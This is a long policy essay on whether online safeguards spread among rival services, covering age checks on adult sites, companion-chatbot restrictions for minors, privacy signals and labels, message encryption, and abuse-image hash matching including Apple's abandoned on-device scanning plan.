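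Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that daily visits across about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third between the introduction of age checks and January 2026. The total includes sites without checks, so any gains at those sites did not offset the losses at the others. Ofcom also tracked 58 sites whose use of checks had not changed since the checks began. Traffic fell sharply at those with checks and stayed broadly level, on average, at those without.

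Ten of the 17 unchecked sites in Ofcom's sample nevertheless gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to around 25,000. The sites with the biggest percentage gains had been very small. In June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had age checks, up from 41 the previous August, but the number had been falling since January as unchecked sites climbed into the top 100.

Part of the overall decline may come from how Similarweb counts visitors. It misses people who turned on a VPN before they began browsing, and it counts a person three times if they visit three sites in a day, so someone who proved their age to one site and gave up the other two would look like two lost visitors. But in a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, 47% of adults said they were watching less pornography since the checks began. Together with the American browsing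 data, this suggests that some people stop when access becomes harder, though most of the evidence comes from adults who were still allowed to watch.

Ofcom has a little direct evidence about children. It recorded the browsing of a panel of 8- to 14-year-olds and found that 8% opened a pornography site in a month, and half of those children opened only sites with age checks. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children met a check and left. Among the five children who had visited pornography sites both in this study and in one before the law, visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight. One 14-year-old boy on the panel, who had earlier visited only Pornhub, went on to try 25 different sites. The group is too small to show how common this is. Most of the children who reached pornography sites had used a search engine immediately beforehand at least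 once. In Ofcom's tests, a third of first-page Google results for general pornography searches led to sites without protections.

Aylo closed Pornhub and its sister sites to new UK users on February 2, 2026, but kept them open to people who had already verified their age. EWN's *Pornhub owner to block new UK users users, citing minors' protection* (2026) quotes Aylo's claim that the law had "diverted traffic to darker, unregulated corners of the internet". Ofcom's data support the claim for some users and some sites, but the market as a whole shrank. Aylo also has a commercial interest in the argument, since it had lost traffic to sites that ignored the rules.

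### The price of a check and the price of a lost visitor

Running the checks is cheap. The services that gave Ofcom enough information paid outside companies a median of about 6 pence per check, and none paid more than 30 pence on average. Those that reported set-up costs mostly put them in the tens of thousands of pounds. Losing visitors, called friction in the earlier calculation, costs services more than running the checks, especially free sites that earn money by showing advertisements to large audiences.

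The loss of revenue can be smaller than the loss of traffic. One service told Ofcom that its revenue had held steady because the remaining users were more active. Paid sites already handle accounts and card payments, so they can add a check with less work, and they earn more from each customer to cover its cost. Among the roughly 200 most popular pornography sites in the UK, around 90% of the busiest had adopted checks by April 2026, compared with a quarter or fewer of the least visited.

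The type of check affects how many people leave. Figures collected by the Free Speech Coalition, which lobbies for the adult industry, suggest that early American checks drove almost everyone away. At JustFor.Fans, three in four visitors left without trying to verify their age, and only 9% of the rest, or 2.25% of all visitors, were willing to finish. At xHamster, 6% tried and half of them succeeded. At those rates, Pornhub would have lost far more than 77% of its audience in Britain.

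British sites offer easier methods, which may explain some of the difference. Facial age estimation accounted for 68% of completed checks on the pornography services that Ofcom examined. When one provider offered five methods, none of them facial estimation, 55% of users chose a check based on their email address and 24% chose one based on their mobile phone company's records. Another provider dropped digital identity services after a week because people were abandoning the long process. A company that must add a safeguard can therefore drive away fewer users by choosing a method that requires less from them, provided it still works. Ofcom does not accept the easiest method, which is to let visitors declare their own age.

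Enforcement makes it riskier for a service to profit from a rival's safeguards. By July 2026 Ofcom had opened 23 investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services had added checks or blocked UK visitors. It had fined seven providers up to £1.35 million each. Ofcom gives priority to growing sites that lack age checks, and when it sets a fine, it considers how much the provider gained commercially from breaking the rules. But an estimate in a BBC interview with an Aylo executive puts the number of adult platforms at 240,000, so a regulator that proceeds site by site may mostly move users to sites it has not yet reached.

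Some sites check ages even in places that don't require it. Researchers at Georgia Tech found age-verification companies' software on more than 1,500 websites in both Georgia and Texas, which require age checks, and on more than 500 in New York, which does not. Most of the New York sites appeared to fall under other states' laws, so this is a modest Brussels effect. But the sites that had the software in Georgia and Texas but not New York evidently turn off their checks where the law doesn't require them, and the researchers found that compliance among adult sites was low overall.

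### Removing content instead of checking ages

Unlike an age check, a content limit takes something away from every user, including adults who can prove their age. Pornhub imposed such a limit under pressure in December 2020, when it removed all videos except those from verified users. Axios' *Pornhub's video purge poses a legal riddle* (2020) reports that Mastercard and Visa had stopped serving the site after a *New York Times* investigation into videos of children and of people who had not consented. The card companies had used their control over payments against the market leader alone.

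Pornhub's purge removed about 80% of its library. In *Asymmetric Content Moderation in Search Markets*, Madio, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) compared daily traffic across sites and countries and found that Pornhub's traffic fell by 41% within a month. Over six months, visits rose by 10% at its mainstream rivals and by 55% at less regulated fringe sites. The fringe sites started smaller, so the percentages overstate the difference in visitor numbers.

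Brown and colleagues, by contrast, found no meaningful movement to fringe sites after the American age-check laws, probably because people whom Pornhub blocked could find similar videos on XVideos, a large site they already knew. Those looking for the videos that Pornhub had deleted may have had to search further, and Madio and colleagues found that many reached fringe sites through search engines. The least careful competitors may therefore gain most when a safeguard removes material that other mainstream sites don't offer.

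After the purge, Pornhub also filed more copyright complaints to have competing sites' pages removed from search results. Madio and colleagues say these complaints targeted rivals that infringed copyright, so they may have been a legitimate defence, but they also hurt the sites that had benefited from Pornhub's safeguard.

Tumblr, a blogging service then owned by Verizon, is a better-known case with weaker evidence. It banned sexually explicit material from December 17, 2018, after Apple removed its app from the App Store over child sexual abuse material. Its chief executive, Jeff D'Onofrio, pointed out that many other sites hosted adult content and wrote, "We will leave it to them," as quoted in International Business Times' *Tumblr Porn Ban Affects Traffic, Twitter Mourns Site’s Death*.

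Similarweb estimated that Tumblr's monthly traffic fell from 521 million in December to 437 million in January and 369.5 million in February. IFLScience and others reported this as a 29% drop, but February is three days shorter than December, and traffic per day fell by about 21%. December is also an imperfect baseline because the ban on adult content covered its second half. The timing makes the ban a likely cause, but without a comparison group nobody can say how much of the decline it caused. Research before the ban had found that as many as 22% of Tumblr's users consumed adult content.

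These figures show that people visited Tumblr less, but not where they went instead. According to Statista, Tumblr's spokesperson called the ban "the right decision" and said it would help the service grow among more types of users. Tumblr was giving up some users in the hope of attracting others, and it also needed to stay in Apple's store. For a service that depends on phones, removal from the store could do more harm than losing a fifth of its traffic.

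### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are AI systems that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Switching between them is harder than switching between video sites, because a user may have spent months developing a particular character and usually cannot move it to another service. But a safeguard that changes the character can remove that reason to stay.

Replika was an early example. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app had no effective way to keep children out. That month, Replika removed erotic role-play for adults as well as children, and far beyond Italy. In March it restored the feature for people who had joined before February 1. The reversal suggests that the company feared losing established customers, many of whom paid for the service, but it does not show how many had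 left.

Character.AI, where users talk to invented or famous characters, went further for teenagers. It announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, and the ban took effect on November 25. No American law then required the ban, but the company acted under legal threat. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write in *Disrupted Companionship* that the decision followed intense legal and regulatory pressure after a 14-year-old user's suicide. His mother had sued the company a year before the announcement. Character.AI was a careful first mover in that its safeguard went beyond its main rivals', but lawsuits had already made the old product expensive to keep.

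Character.AI's larger competitors chose narrower limits. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. In January 2026 it began using age prediction, which guesses from a person's behaviour whether they are under 18 and gives likely minors a more restricted service. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters while it worked on a new version. These safeguards arrived within months of one another, which is consistent with an industry norm forming. But the timing is weak evidence that OpenAI and Meta were copying Character.AI, because all three companies faced similar lawsuits, public criticism and questions from regulators.

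Teenagers restricted by one service's age limits can also turn to another service. A 16-year-old who can no longer talk freely to a character on Character.AI can still talk to ChatGPT, which many people use for companionship although OpenAI designed it as a general assistant. Age prediction is easier for users than a document check because most adults never have to do anything, but it may miss more children. Ofcom has long doubted this kind of system and says some social media services using it may have failed to identify large numbers of their child users.

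Do and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how users react to such changes. They collected 30 events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company altered or ended people's relationships with an AI companion. They used software to measure signs of distress in Reddit posts before and after each event, adjusting for trends in unrelated communities. Anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal expression all rose immediately. The reaction was generally worse when the company removed features that sustained the relationship. It was also worse on several measures when the company offered users little help with the change.

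This evidence shows that users were distressed, but not whether they moved to other services. A person who complains on Reddit may keep using the service, while another may leave without posting anything. The sample also favours unpopular changes, because Do and colleagues included an event only if users had visibly objected or had lost their companion altogether. Users also protest changes that have nothing to do with safeguards. OpenAI set off a wave of complaints in August 2025 when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had presented as an upgrade.

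The closest evidence of users switching services in Do and colleagues' review comes from the closure of the companion app Soulmate. Banks collected answers from 58 users around the time of the shutdown. They often described the loss as a kind of death, and many tried to recreate their companion on another platform. This shows that attachment to a character does not always tie people to the company that runs it. But Soulmate's users had no choice about leaving, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how many Replika or Character.AI users would leave while those services were still running.

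The distress also matters for how a company introduces a safeguard. Do and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when they were warned that an AI interaction would end, especially if they were strongly attached. Character.AI gave about four weeks' notice. Giving notice is a small burden on a company, but it also gives users time to find a replacement.

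California has since narrowed the gap between companion services by setting a legal minimum. Its law SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell people that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was human. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue. China put human-like companion services under a common set of rules, the Interim Measures, on July 15, 2026.

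SB 243 makes some safeguards a legal minimum, so a company no longer loses users in California by being the only one to interrupt long conversations. But the law does not require companies to exclude minors from open-ended chat, the part of Character.AI's decision that hurt its business most, so rivals can still legally compete for the teenagers it turns away. The law's extra protections for minors also apply to users the operator knows are minors, so a company that does more to identify them takes on more duties.

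## Privacy defaults: browser signals, encryption and app labels

California has also made a privacy safeguard a legal minimum, but only after a voluntary version failed. With this safeguard, a user's web browser sends every site a request not to track them or sell their data. Three other privacy safeguards had different outcomes: browsers that block third-party cookies, encryption that stops a messaging company from reading its users' messages, and app-store labels that list the data each app collects. All four require little effort from users once they are on, so users have little reason to leave. Their spread has depended more on the companies that stood to lose data or income than on users.

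The case test gives these answers as of December 2026:

| Safeguard | Who moved first | Who bears the cost | Can users see the benefit? | Did rivals copy it? | Law or gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out signal | Two privacy advocates, then Microsoft with a default | Advertisers and websites | Only if sites confirm that they obey | Browsers copied the first version, but most sites ignored it | At least 12 US states make sites obey |
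| Cookie blocking | Apple | Advertisers and websites | Barely | Mozilla did, Google did not | No law requires it |
| Message encryption | Apple, among the large services | The messaging company, which can no longer scan messages | Barely | WhatsApp and Messenger did, TikTok did not | British pressure ended a related Apple feature |
| App labels | Apple | App developers | Yes, if the label is accurate | Google did | Both app stores require them |

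### Do Not Track

In 2007, American consumer groups asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, for a Do Not Track list modelled on the national Do Not Call list. Zimmeck (2026), in *Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings*, describes how the privacy advocates Chris Soghoian and Sid Stamm then wrote a Firefox add-on that attached an extra line, called a header, to every request the browser sent to a website. The header meant that the user objected to tracking, but it blocked nothing, so a site could receive it and keep tracking the user. Every major browser eventually offered a Do Not Track setting, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking.

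Advertisers at first agreed to honour the Do Not Track signal as long as browsers did not turn it on by default. Members of the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of trade associations, made that commitment at a White House event in February 2012, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Sets Do Not Track as Default in Internet Explorer 10*. The condition limited the promise's effect on advertisers, because most people never change their privacy settings. The alliance had run its own opt-out tool since 2010, and only a little over a million people had used it to make a choice.

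On May 31, 2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Microsoft's chief privacy officer, Brendon Lynch, hoped that many people would "make a conscious choice to share information" in return for personalised advertisements, as quoted in Next TV's *Advertiers Concerned Over Explorer Default Do-Not-Track*. Internet Explorer was then one of the most popular browsers, so advertisers would have lost data on a large share of the public instead of only the small group who turned the signal on themselves.

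That October, the Digital Advertising Alliance's *DAA Statement on DNT Browser Settings* told the coalition's more than 5,000 member companies that they did not have to honour signals set by browser makers. It argued that an automatic signal "represents browser-manufacturer choice". Roy Fielding, who co-edited the Do Not Track standard, wrote a change to Apache, a popular program for running websites, that made it disregard the signal from Internet Explorer 10. The change would also have discarded the signals of people who did object to tracking, since the header was the same whether the user or Microsoft had chosen it. Apache's developers reversed the change within weeks.

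Mozilla left the signal off in Firefox because it wanted the setting to reflect the user's own decision. This argument has some merit, but it applies equally to the opposite default, because a person who has never opened the settings menu has not chosen to allow tracking either.

Zimmeck calls Microsoft's decision fateful, but it probably wasn't the only cause of Do Not Track's failure. A California law that took effect in 2014 required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but not to obey it. Most stated in their privacy policies that they did not respect it. They ignored it from Firefox users who had turned it on themselves, as well as from Internet Explorer users whose browser had turned it on by default. Microsoft's default gave advertisers a respectable reason to refuse, but they also had a commercial reason and faced no penalty for refusing.

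### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC), the successor to Do Not Track, works in almost the same way but is backed by law. *Technical Report* (2025) records that Zimmeck and Ashkan Soltani proposed it in 2020, with backing from Mozilla, Brave, DuckDuckGo, *The New York Times* and others. California already gave people the right to stop businesses from selling or sharing their personal information. In 2020 the state adopted regulations requiring businesses to treat a browser signal as a request to use that right, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

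The California attorney general's 2022 settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora showed that ignoring GPC could break the law. Later cases against Healthline, Disney, Tractor Supply and PlayOn Sports also involved the signal. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026) lists 12 states that require businesses to honour such signals, with Louisiana due to join in 2027 and Vermont in 2028. Businesses in California must also show users whether they have processed the signal, so users can see at least part of the benefit, which they never could with Do Not Track.

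Compliance with GPC is still poor. In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) used an automated browser to visit 7,896 popular websites from computers in California, first without GPC and then with it. Many sites record a visitor's privacy choice in a standard code that advertisers can read. With GPC on, only 46.6% of sites using an older version of this code and 47.2% of those using the newer version recorded an opt-out. In an earlier study, the figure for the newer version was 15% in April 2024, so compliance may be improving, although the two samples differed.

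The code matters only if advertisers receive it and act on it. In the first crawl, 82.7% of the advertisers that Aziz and Wilson observed were never sent it. They also tried opting out through sites' consent tools and by inserting the code themselves. With each method, between 54% and 60% of sites loaded fewer files from advertisers, but almost none stopped loading them entirely. Some of the continued loading was probably legal, because a business may keep passing data to a contractor that promises not to use it for its own purposes, though outsiders cannot see those contracts to check. The GPC test also took place in August 2025, a month before California, Colorado and Connecticut began a joint enforcement campaign.

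When California passed its browser law in 2025, most people used browsers that did not offer GPC. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo offered the signal, but Chrome, Safari and Microsoft Edge did not, according to TrueVault, a privacy-compliance company. Chrome and Safari alone had 80% to 85% of the market. From January 1, 2027, the law requires every browser to let Californians turn on an opt-out signal, on both computers and phones. *California's Opt Me Out Act* (Mahoney, 2026) describes it as the first such law in the United States. An earlier version analysed by the California State Assembly also covered phones' operating systems, but the final law covers only browsers.

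The law requires browsers to offer the setting but not to turn it on, so the argument over Microsoft's default has returned. Colorado rejects default-on signals from browsers that come with a device, but makes an exception for privacy software that people install themselves. The same browser can therefore protect people automatically if they download it, but not if it came with their phone.

Zimmeck argues that Colorado's rule limits competition over privacy. On this view, people who buy an Apple device because Apple advertises privacy have already made a choice, so Safari should be free to send the signal by default. California's rules are closer to this position because they count using a product designed for privacy as a choice. Zimmeck has an interest in GPC's success, but the point about competition holds, because Colorado's rule stops the maker of a pre-installed browser from offering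 a stronger default than its rivals. If most people leave their settings alone, the 2027 requirement may do little more than give people who already care about tracking a more convenient way to opt out.

### Third-party cookies

A browser can block cookies without websites' cooperation by refusing to store them or send them back. Apple began restricting third-party cookies in Safari in 2017 and blocked them all by default in 2020. Mozilla started blocking cookies from known trackers by default in 2019. Google announced a similar plan for Chrome, the most widely used browser, but abandoned it.

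How each company earns its money largely explains these choices. CMA's *Appendix J*, part of a study by the UK's competition regulator, distinguishes two kinds of web advertising. Search engines choose advertisements mainly by the words someone has just typed, so they need little other personal data. Banner advertisements on other websites often depend on knowing who the visitor is and what they have done elsewhere.

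Apple makes most of its money from devices and services. Mozilla has long relied on payments from search engines, chiefly Google, for a prominent place in Firefox, and Google has also paid Apple a share of its revenue from Safari searches. Those payments come from search advertising, which works well enough without third-party cookies. Apple and Mozilla could therefore block these cookies at little cost to themselves while other companies lost revenue. But Google also sells advertising space on other companies' websites, so blocking them threatened part of its own business.

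Google's revenue explains why it wanted a replacement for cookies before giving them up, but not why it eventually kept them. Google might have gained business from weaker advertising companies even as its own banner sales suffered. In 2021 the UK regulator began investigating whether Google's plan to replace cookies would strengthen its hold on advertising.

GPC also fits this pattern poorly. Safari still lacked the signal in 2025, although sending it would have cost Apple about as little as blocking cookies did. A company seems more willing to adopt a safeguard when its business model makes the safeguard cheap, but it may still choose not to.

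Advertisers have also found ways around the blocking. A website can run an advertiser's code that stores a cookie in the website's own name, so the browser doesn't treat it as a third-party cookie. Aziz and Wilson found a median of eight such cookies on sites that used OneTrust, the most common consent tool. Browser makers have to keep updating their safeguards to keep them effective, whereas a legal duty such as the one behind GPC applies however the site stores the data.

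### The spread of message encryption

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it, and the company that carries the message cannot read it. Apple built this protection into iMessage in 2011. Signal, a messaging app run by a non-profit foundation, published its encryption method for anyone to use. WhatsApp adopted that method and finished extending it to all its users in 2016. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, began making end-to-end encryption the default in Messenger in December 2023.

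In encrypted messaging, rivals copied the protection itself. Signal had made it easier to copy by doing much of the technical work in public. WhatsApp already had about a billion users and could protect all their conversations through an update, so nobody had to persuade friends to switch apps. Users lost little convenience, and WhatsApp did not earn its money by reading messages.

Users can't see encryption, so a company can hardly win customers with it alone. Signal supplied the encryption method used by WhatsApp, its much larger competitor, and WhatsApp's users then had less reason to switch. A first mover can therefore spread a safeguard and lose its own main advantage in doing so. A non-profit may accept that result more readily than a company with investors.

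### Where encryption went backwards

MacRumors' *PSA* (2026) reports that Instagram, which Meta also owns, had instead offered encrypted messages as an option since 2023. In March 2026, Meta changed a help page to say that the option would end on May 8, and it did. Meta said it ended the option because "very few people were opting in". Help Net Security's *Meta ditches end-to-end encrypted messaging on Instagram* notes that Meta told people who wanted encryption to use WhatsApp.

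Sifaoui (2026), in *Built to fail*, objects that Meta's design kept use of Instagram's encryption low. The feature was off by default and available only in some regions. The MIT experiment on digital wallets, in which small obstacles swayed students' choices, supports this. Low use of an optional setting is therefore poor evidence that people do not want it, although it does not show that they do. A company could measure demand better by turning encryption on for a random group and counting how many people turned it off.

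Other pressures may have mattered more. Gioino (2026), in *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted*, points out that 11 days after Instagram's change, platforms had to start complying with a US law that requires them to remove intimate images shared without consent. Without encryption, Meta can also scan messages for scams and other abuse. But if hardly anyone used encryption, removing it gave Meta few additional messages to scan, unless scammers and other abusers were especially likely to use it.

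TikTok went further and presented its lack of end-to-end encryption as a safeguard. A spokesperson told Gioino that this made the service "undesirable for those who would attempt to share illegal material". Companies can therefore justify not copying a safeguard by arguing that it undermines another. This conflict is sharpest when it comes to detecting child abuse.

Meta risked little by removing the option. Instagram's users stay for the people and posts they follow, and those who leave to have private conversations may well move to WhatsApp, which Meta also owns. Meta can then keep encryption only where it is an important part of the product. An independent company with only one app would have to weigh the possible loss of those users more carefully.

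Legal pressure led Apple to stop offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in the United Kingdom in February 2025. The optional feature extends end-to-end encryption to most data in Apple's iCloud service, including phone backups. The government had reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data. iMessages remained encrypted, but without the feature, an iCloud backup can contain the key to them, and Apple can unlock that backup.

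In this case, the government's demand limited privacy instead of setting a minimum for it. Because software is easy to vary by region, Apple could withdraw the feature in one country and keep protecting users elsewhere.

### Privacy labels and downloads

Since December 14, 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label whenever they submit a new app or an update. The label divides data into three groups: data used to track the user, data linked to the user's identity, and data not linked to it. Within these groups, developers choose from 14 types of data, such as location and contact details. People could use this information to choose another app, but the label does not limit what an app may collect.

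*The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (Bian, Ma and Tang, 2023) compared the iPhone and Android versions of popular apps in the United States from January 2020 to August 2021, before Google introduced its own privacy labels. After an app published its Apple privacy label, weekly downloads of the iPhone version fell by about 14% relative to the Android version, and revenue from users fell by about 15%.

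iPhone downloads fell most for the apps that declared the most types of data. In the top quarter, they fell by around 20% in the United States and Canada and 12% in the United Kingdom. The quarter that declared the fewest types saw no clear change. The fall was 5.9 percentage points smaller for apps in the top tenth of their category by market share, perhaps because they were harder to replace. This pattern matches the hidden-quality model's prediction, but careful apps benefited mainly because their competitors were hurt. Among 1,284 apps available in all ten countries studied, careful apps showed some sign of a gain, but that estimate was less certain.

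Jin (2023), discussing the paper at a webinar, asked how much of the effect came from Apple's tracking prompt rather than the labels. Apple introduced the prompt in April 2021, during the study. Developers often find new users through personalised advertisements, so the prompt could have reduced downloads even if nobody read the labels. Apps that tracked people would probably have lost the most downloads.

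The timing partly answers this objection. Many apps published their labels in December 2020 and January 2021, and downloads began to fall in the first week, months before the prompt. But the gap kept growing, and its later growth may reflect both the labels and the prompt. The 14% is therefore better read as a high estimate of the labels' effect alone.

A second study, *Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand* (Garg and Telang, 2022), found a much smaller effect among the top 100 iPhone apps in each category. Free apps slipped in the rankings by about 0.5% after publishing a label, or a quarter of a place for an app ranked 50th, and there was no clear effect on paid apps. The two studies' results do not necessarily conflict, because a ranking only compares apps with one another. If labels reduced every app's downloads by the same percentage, the order would not change. The second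 study also had no Android comparison, which makes its estimate less useful for judging the total effect.

Developers hardly changed the data collection they declared. Bian and colleagues found that no more than 2.6% of apps altered their labels in any quarter, and in an average month more apps added data than removed it. Jin wondered why developers would do so little if their customers were reacting so strongly. The data may have been worth more to developers than the lost downloads, or many developers may not have been able to tell that the label caused the loss.

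### Did Google copy the protection or the notice?

Google announced its own labels in May 2021, five months after Apple's appeared, and they became compulsory in July 2022. Google's Data Safety section separates the data an app collects from the data it shares with other companies, and describes how the developer keeps the data secure. Labels became an industry norm across the two main app stores in 19 months, without a law requiring them.

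Google copied the labels but not the tracking prompt. Labels cost Google little because developers write them, and people can read a label and still let Google's advertising business collect the data. The prompt would have cut off data by default, which threatened Google's income.

The notice is also unreliable. *Lalaine* (2022) compared the labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with the data those apps sent, and 67% of the labels did not match, according to *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023). That paper also cites a Mozilla study of 40 top Android apps, in which nearly 80% of the labels contradicted the app's privacy policy. *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023) examined far more Android apps and found inconsistencies in at least 40%.

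A newer audit, *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026), reports an even higher figure. It used a language model to extract data practices from the privacy policies of 6,051 Android apps, compared them with Google's labels, and found at least one mismatch in more than 90% of the apps. That figure is less serious than it sounds, because the audit compared both collection and sharing for 14 categories of data, which gave each app 28 chances to show a mismatch. If random errors affected 5% of these comparisons, about three-quarters of fully consistent apps would appear to have a mismatch.

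The share of individual entries that disagreed is more informative, at 33% for collection and 31% for sharing. In most of these cases, the label omitted a practice that the policy described. Some omissions may be legitimate, since a company doesn't always have to report transfers to its contractors as sharing on the label, even if its policy describes them. Unlike *Lalaine*, this audit did not test what the apps actually did.

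False labels weaken the incentive that Bian and colleagues observed. An app that truthfully declares extensive tracking may lose customers to one that tracks just as much but leaves it off the label. Bian and colleagues found that apps from publicly listed companies declared more data than equally popular apps from private firms. They suggest that listed companies may collect more, or may report more carefully because they face more scrutiny. If the second explanation is right, honest reporting puts careful companies at a market disadvantage until the app stores check the labels.

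## Child safety: abuse-image detection and default teen settings

Most of the largest online services adopted software that detects child sexual abuse images in the decade after 2009, though no law required it. Unlike a privacy label, which gives a phone's owner some information, this software does nothing for the people who use the service, because it protects the children in the pictures. On the externality argument, companies should therefore be slow to pay for it. Apple later designed a version that would have revealed less about its users, but withdrew it before launch.

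### How a computer recognises a known image

A hash is a short string of numbers that a computer calculates from a file. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, changing one pixel changes the whole string, so anyone could escape detection by resizing a picture. Small changes to a picture change its perceptual hash only slightly.

Microsoft developed PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash, in 2009 with Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College. It converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it to a standard size, divides it into a grid and measures how sharply the brightness changes in each part. The result is a list of 144 numbers.

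Suppose a known abuse image has the hash 20, 80, 140, 60 (an invented example, shorter than a real hash). A smaller copy of the image has the hash 21, 79, 141, 60, so the differences between corresponding numbers add up to 3. For an unrelated holiday photograph with the hash 90, 10, 30, 200, the differences add up to 390. A service that treats any total below 20 as a match would catch the copy and ignore the holiday photograph.

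The service compares uploads with a list of hashes of images that analysts have confirmed as abuse. When it finds a match, the company removes the picture and reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house, which passes the report to the police. The method does not analyse what a picture shows, so it cannot find an abuse image that nobody has catalogued.

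Finding new abuse images takes a classifier, a program that judges the content of a picture, and classifiers can mistake innocent photographs for abuse. In 2021 Google's classifier flagged photographs that a San Francisco father had taken of his young son for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google kept his account closed. Hash matching rarely harms innocent users in this way, which helps explain why it met so little resistance.

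### Why PhotoDNA spread

Microsoft donated PhotoDNA to NCMEC in December 2009 and let other companies use it for free. Facebook adopted it in 2011 and Twitter in 2013. In 2015 Microsoft added a free cloud version for companies too small to run the software themselves. Google built its own matching tools, and Facebook published the code for two more in 2019.

The list of hashes mattered as much as the software. A company could hardly build one alone, because possessing the images is a crime. NCMEC and its British counterpart, the Internet Watch Foundation, maintain and share lists, so a newcomer can immediately use years of analysts' work.

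Free software and shared lists brought the running cost of scanning close to zero, and it added almost no friction, because ordinary users notice nothing when they upload a picture. The safeguard attracted no customers, but it drove away only people whom no company wanted to keep, and a service without it risked a scandal. Microsoft lost no sales by helping its rivals, because it had never hoped to sell more software by being the only company that scanned.

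US law requires companies to report abuse images they find, but not to look for them. In the United Kingdom, under codes of practice in force since March 2025, Ofcom expects many file-sharing services and larger services with a high risk of abuse images to use hash matching, though not on private messages. Hash matching began as an industry norm and is now becoming a legal minimum in the UK.

### Uneven reporting

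A company that does not look has little to report, and NCMEC's figures by company for 2023 show how much practice varies:

| Service | Reports to NCMEC, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Facebook | 17.8 million |
| Instagram | 11.4 million |
| Google | 1.5 million |
| WhatsApp | 1.4 million |
| Snapchat | 713,000 |
| TikTok | 590,000 |
| Apple | 267 |

Meta's three services sent about 85% of the 36.2 million reports that year. A high count can reflect a large audience, thorough scanning or many copies of one viral picture, so it does not show that these services are the most dangerous for children. Companies also differ in how much useful detail they send. WhatsApp cannot read its users' messages, but it can check profile pictures and act on complaints.

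Apple's size does not explain why it makes so few reports of abuse images. People mostly use iCloud to store pictures rather than publish them, which should lower the number, but Google also stores private photographs and made more than 5,000 times as many reports. The British charity NSPCC found that police in England and Wales had linked Apple's services to 337 abuse-image offences in the year to March 2023, which is more than the number of reports Apple made worldwide in all of 2023.

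Encryption can also reduce the number of reports. *Meta executives warned encryption would hinder child safety* (The Sun Daily, 2026) describes internal documents in which senior safety officials at Meta raised that concern before the company encrypted its messaging services. Total reports to NCMEC fell to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because of a new way of bundling duplicates, and NCMEC linked part of the fall to encryption.

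### Apple's plan to match images on the phone

Other companies match pictures on their own servers, where they can see everything a user has stored. On August 5, 2021, Apple announced a system for iCloud Photos that would start the comparison on the phone:

1. Apple would put a scrambled list of hashes on every phone, using only hashes supplied by at least two child-protection organisations in different countries.
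2. Before uploading a picture to iCloud Photos, the phone would calculate its hash with a program called NeuralHash and attach an encrypted voucher recording the result. Neither the phone nor its owner would learn whether the picture matched.
3. Apple would be unable to open any voucher until an account had about 30 matches.
4. Apple's staff would then look at the matching pictures and, if they were abuse images, close the account and report it to NCMEC.

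Apple set the threshold at 30 matches to avoid flagging accounts by accident. In its tests, NeuralHash wrongly matched three of 100 million innocent pictures, but Apple assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with a million innocent photographs would have one false match on average and almost no chance of having 30. Apple estimated the risk of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion a year.

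That calculation covers only accidental matches. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing iPhone software and deliberately produced pairs of unrelated pictures with the same hash. An attacker might use such pictures to frame someone or overwhelm the reviewers with false matches. Apple replied that a second, secret hash on its servers would filter out these pictures before any person saw them.

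The most influential objection was about who controls the list, because a phone cannot distinguish the hash of an abuse image from the hash of a protest poster. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by fourteen security researchers including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two founders of modern cryptography, argued that once phones could search their owners' files, governments would demand searches for other things. More than 90 civil-liberties groups asked Apple to drop the plan. Apple said it would refuse such demands and would use the same list everywhere, so that no country could quietly add to it. Keeping that promise would depend on Apple's ability to resist court orders in countries where it wants to sell phones.

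Child-protection groups and Farid supported Apple. They could point out that the company would learn less about innocent users than competitors that scanned on their servers, and that anyone could avoid the system by turning off iCloud Photos. Both sides had a case, and they disagreed mainly about how the system might be used later. Apple's design would have been more private than server scanning at launch, but it would also have created a tool easier to extend to files that never left the phone.

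Apple postponed its plan to scan for abuse images in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, the same day it announced Advanced Data Protection, its optional encryption for iCloud. By August 2023 Apple was making its critics' argument, writing to a campaign group that scanning could lead to a "slippery slope of unintended consequences".

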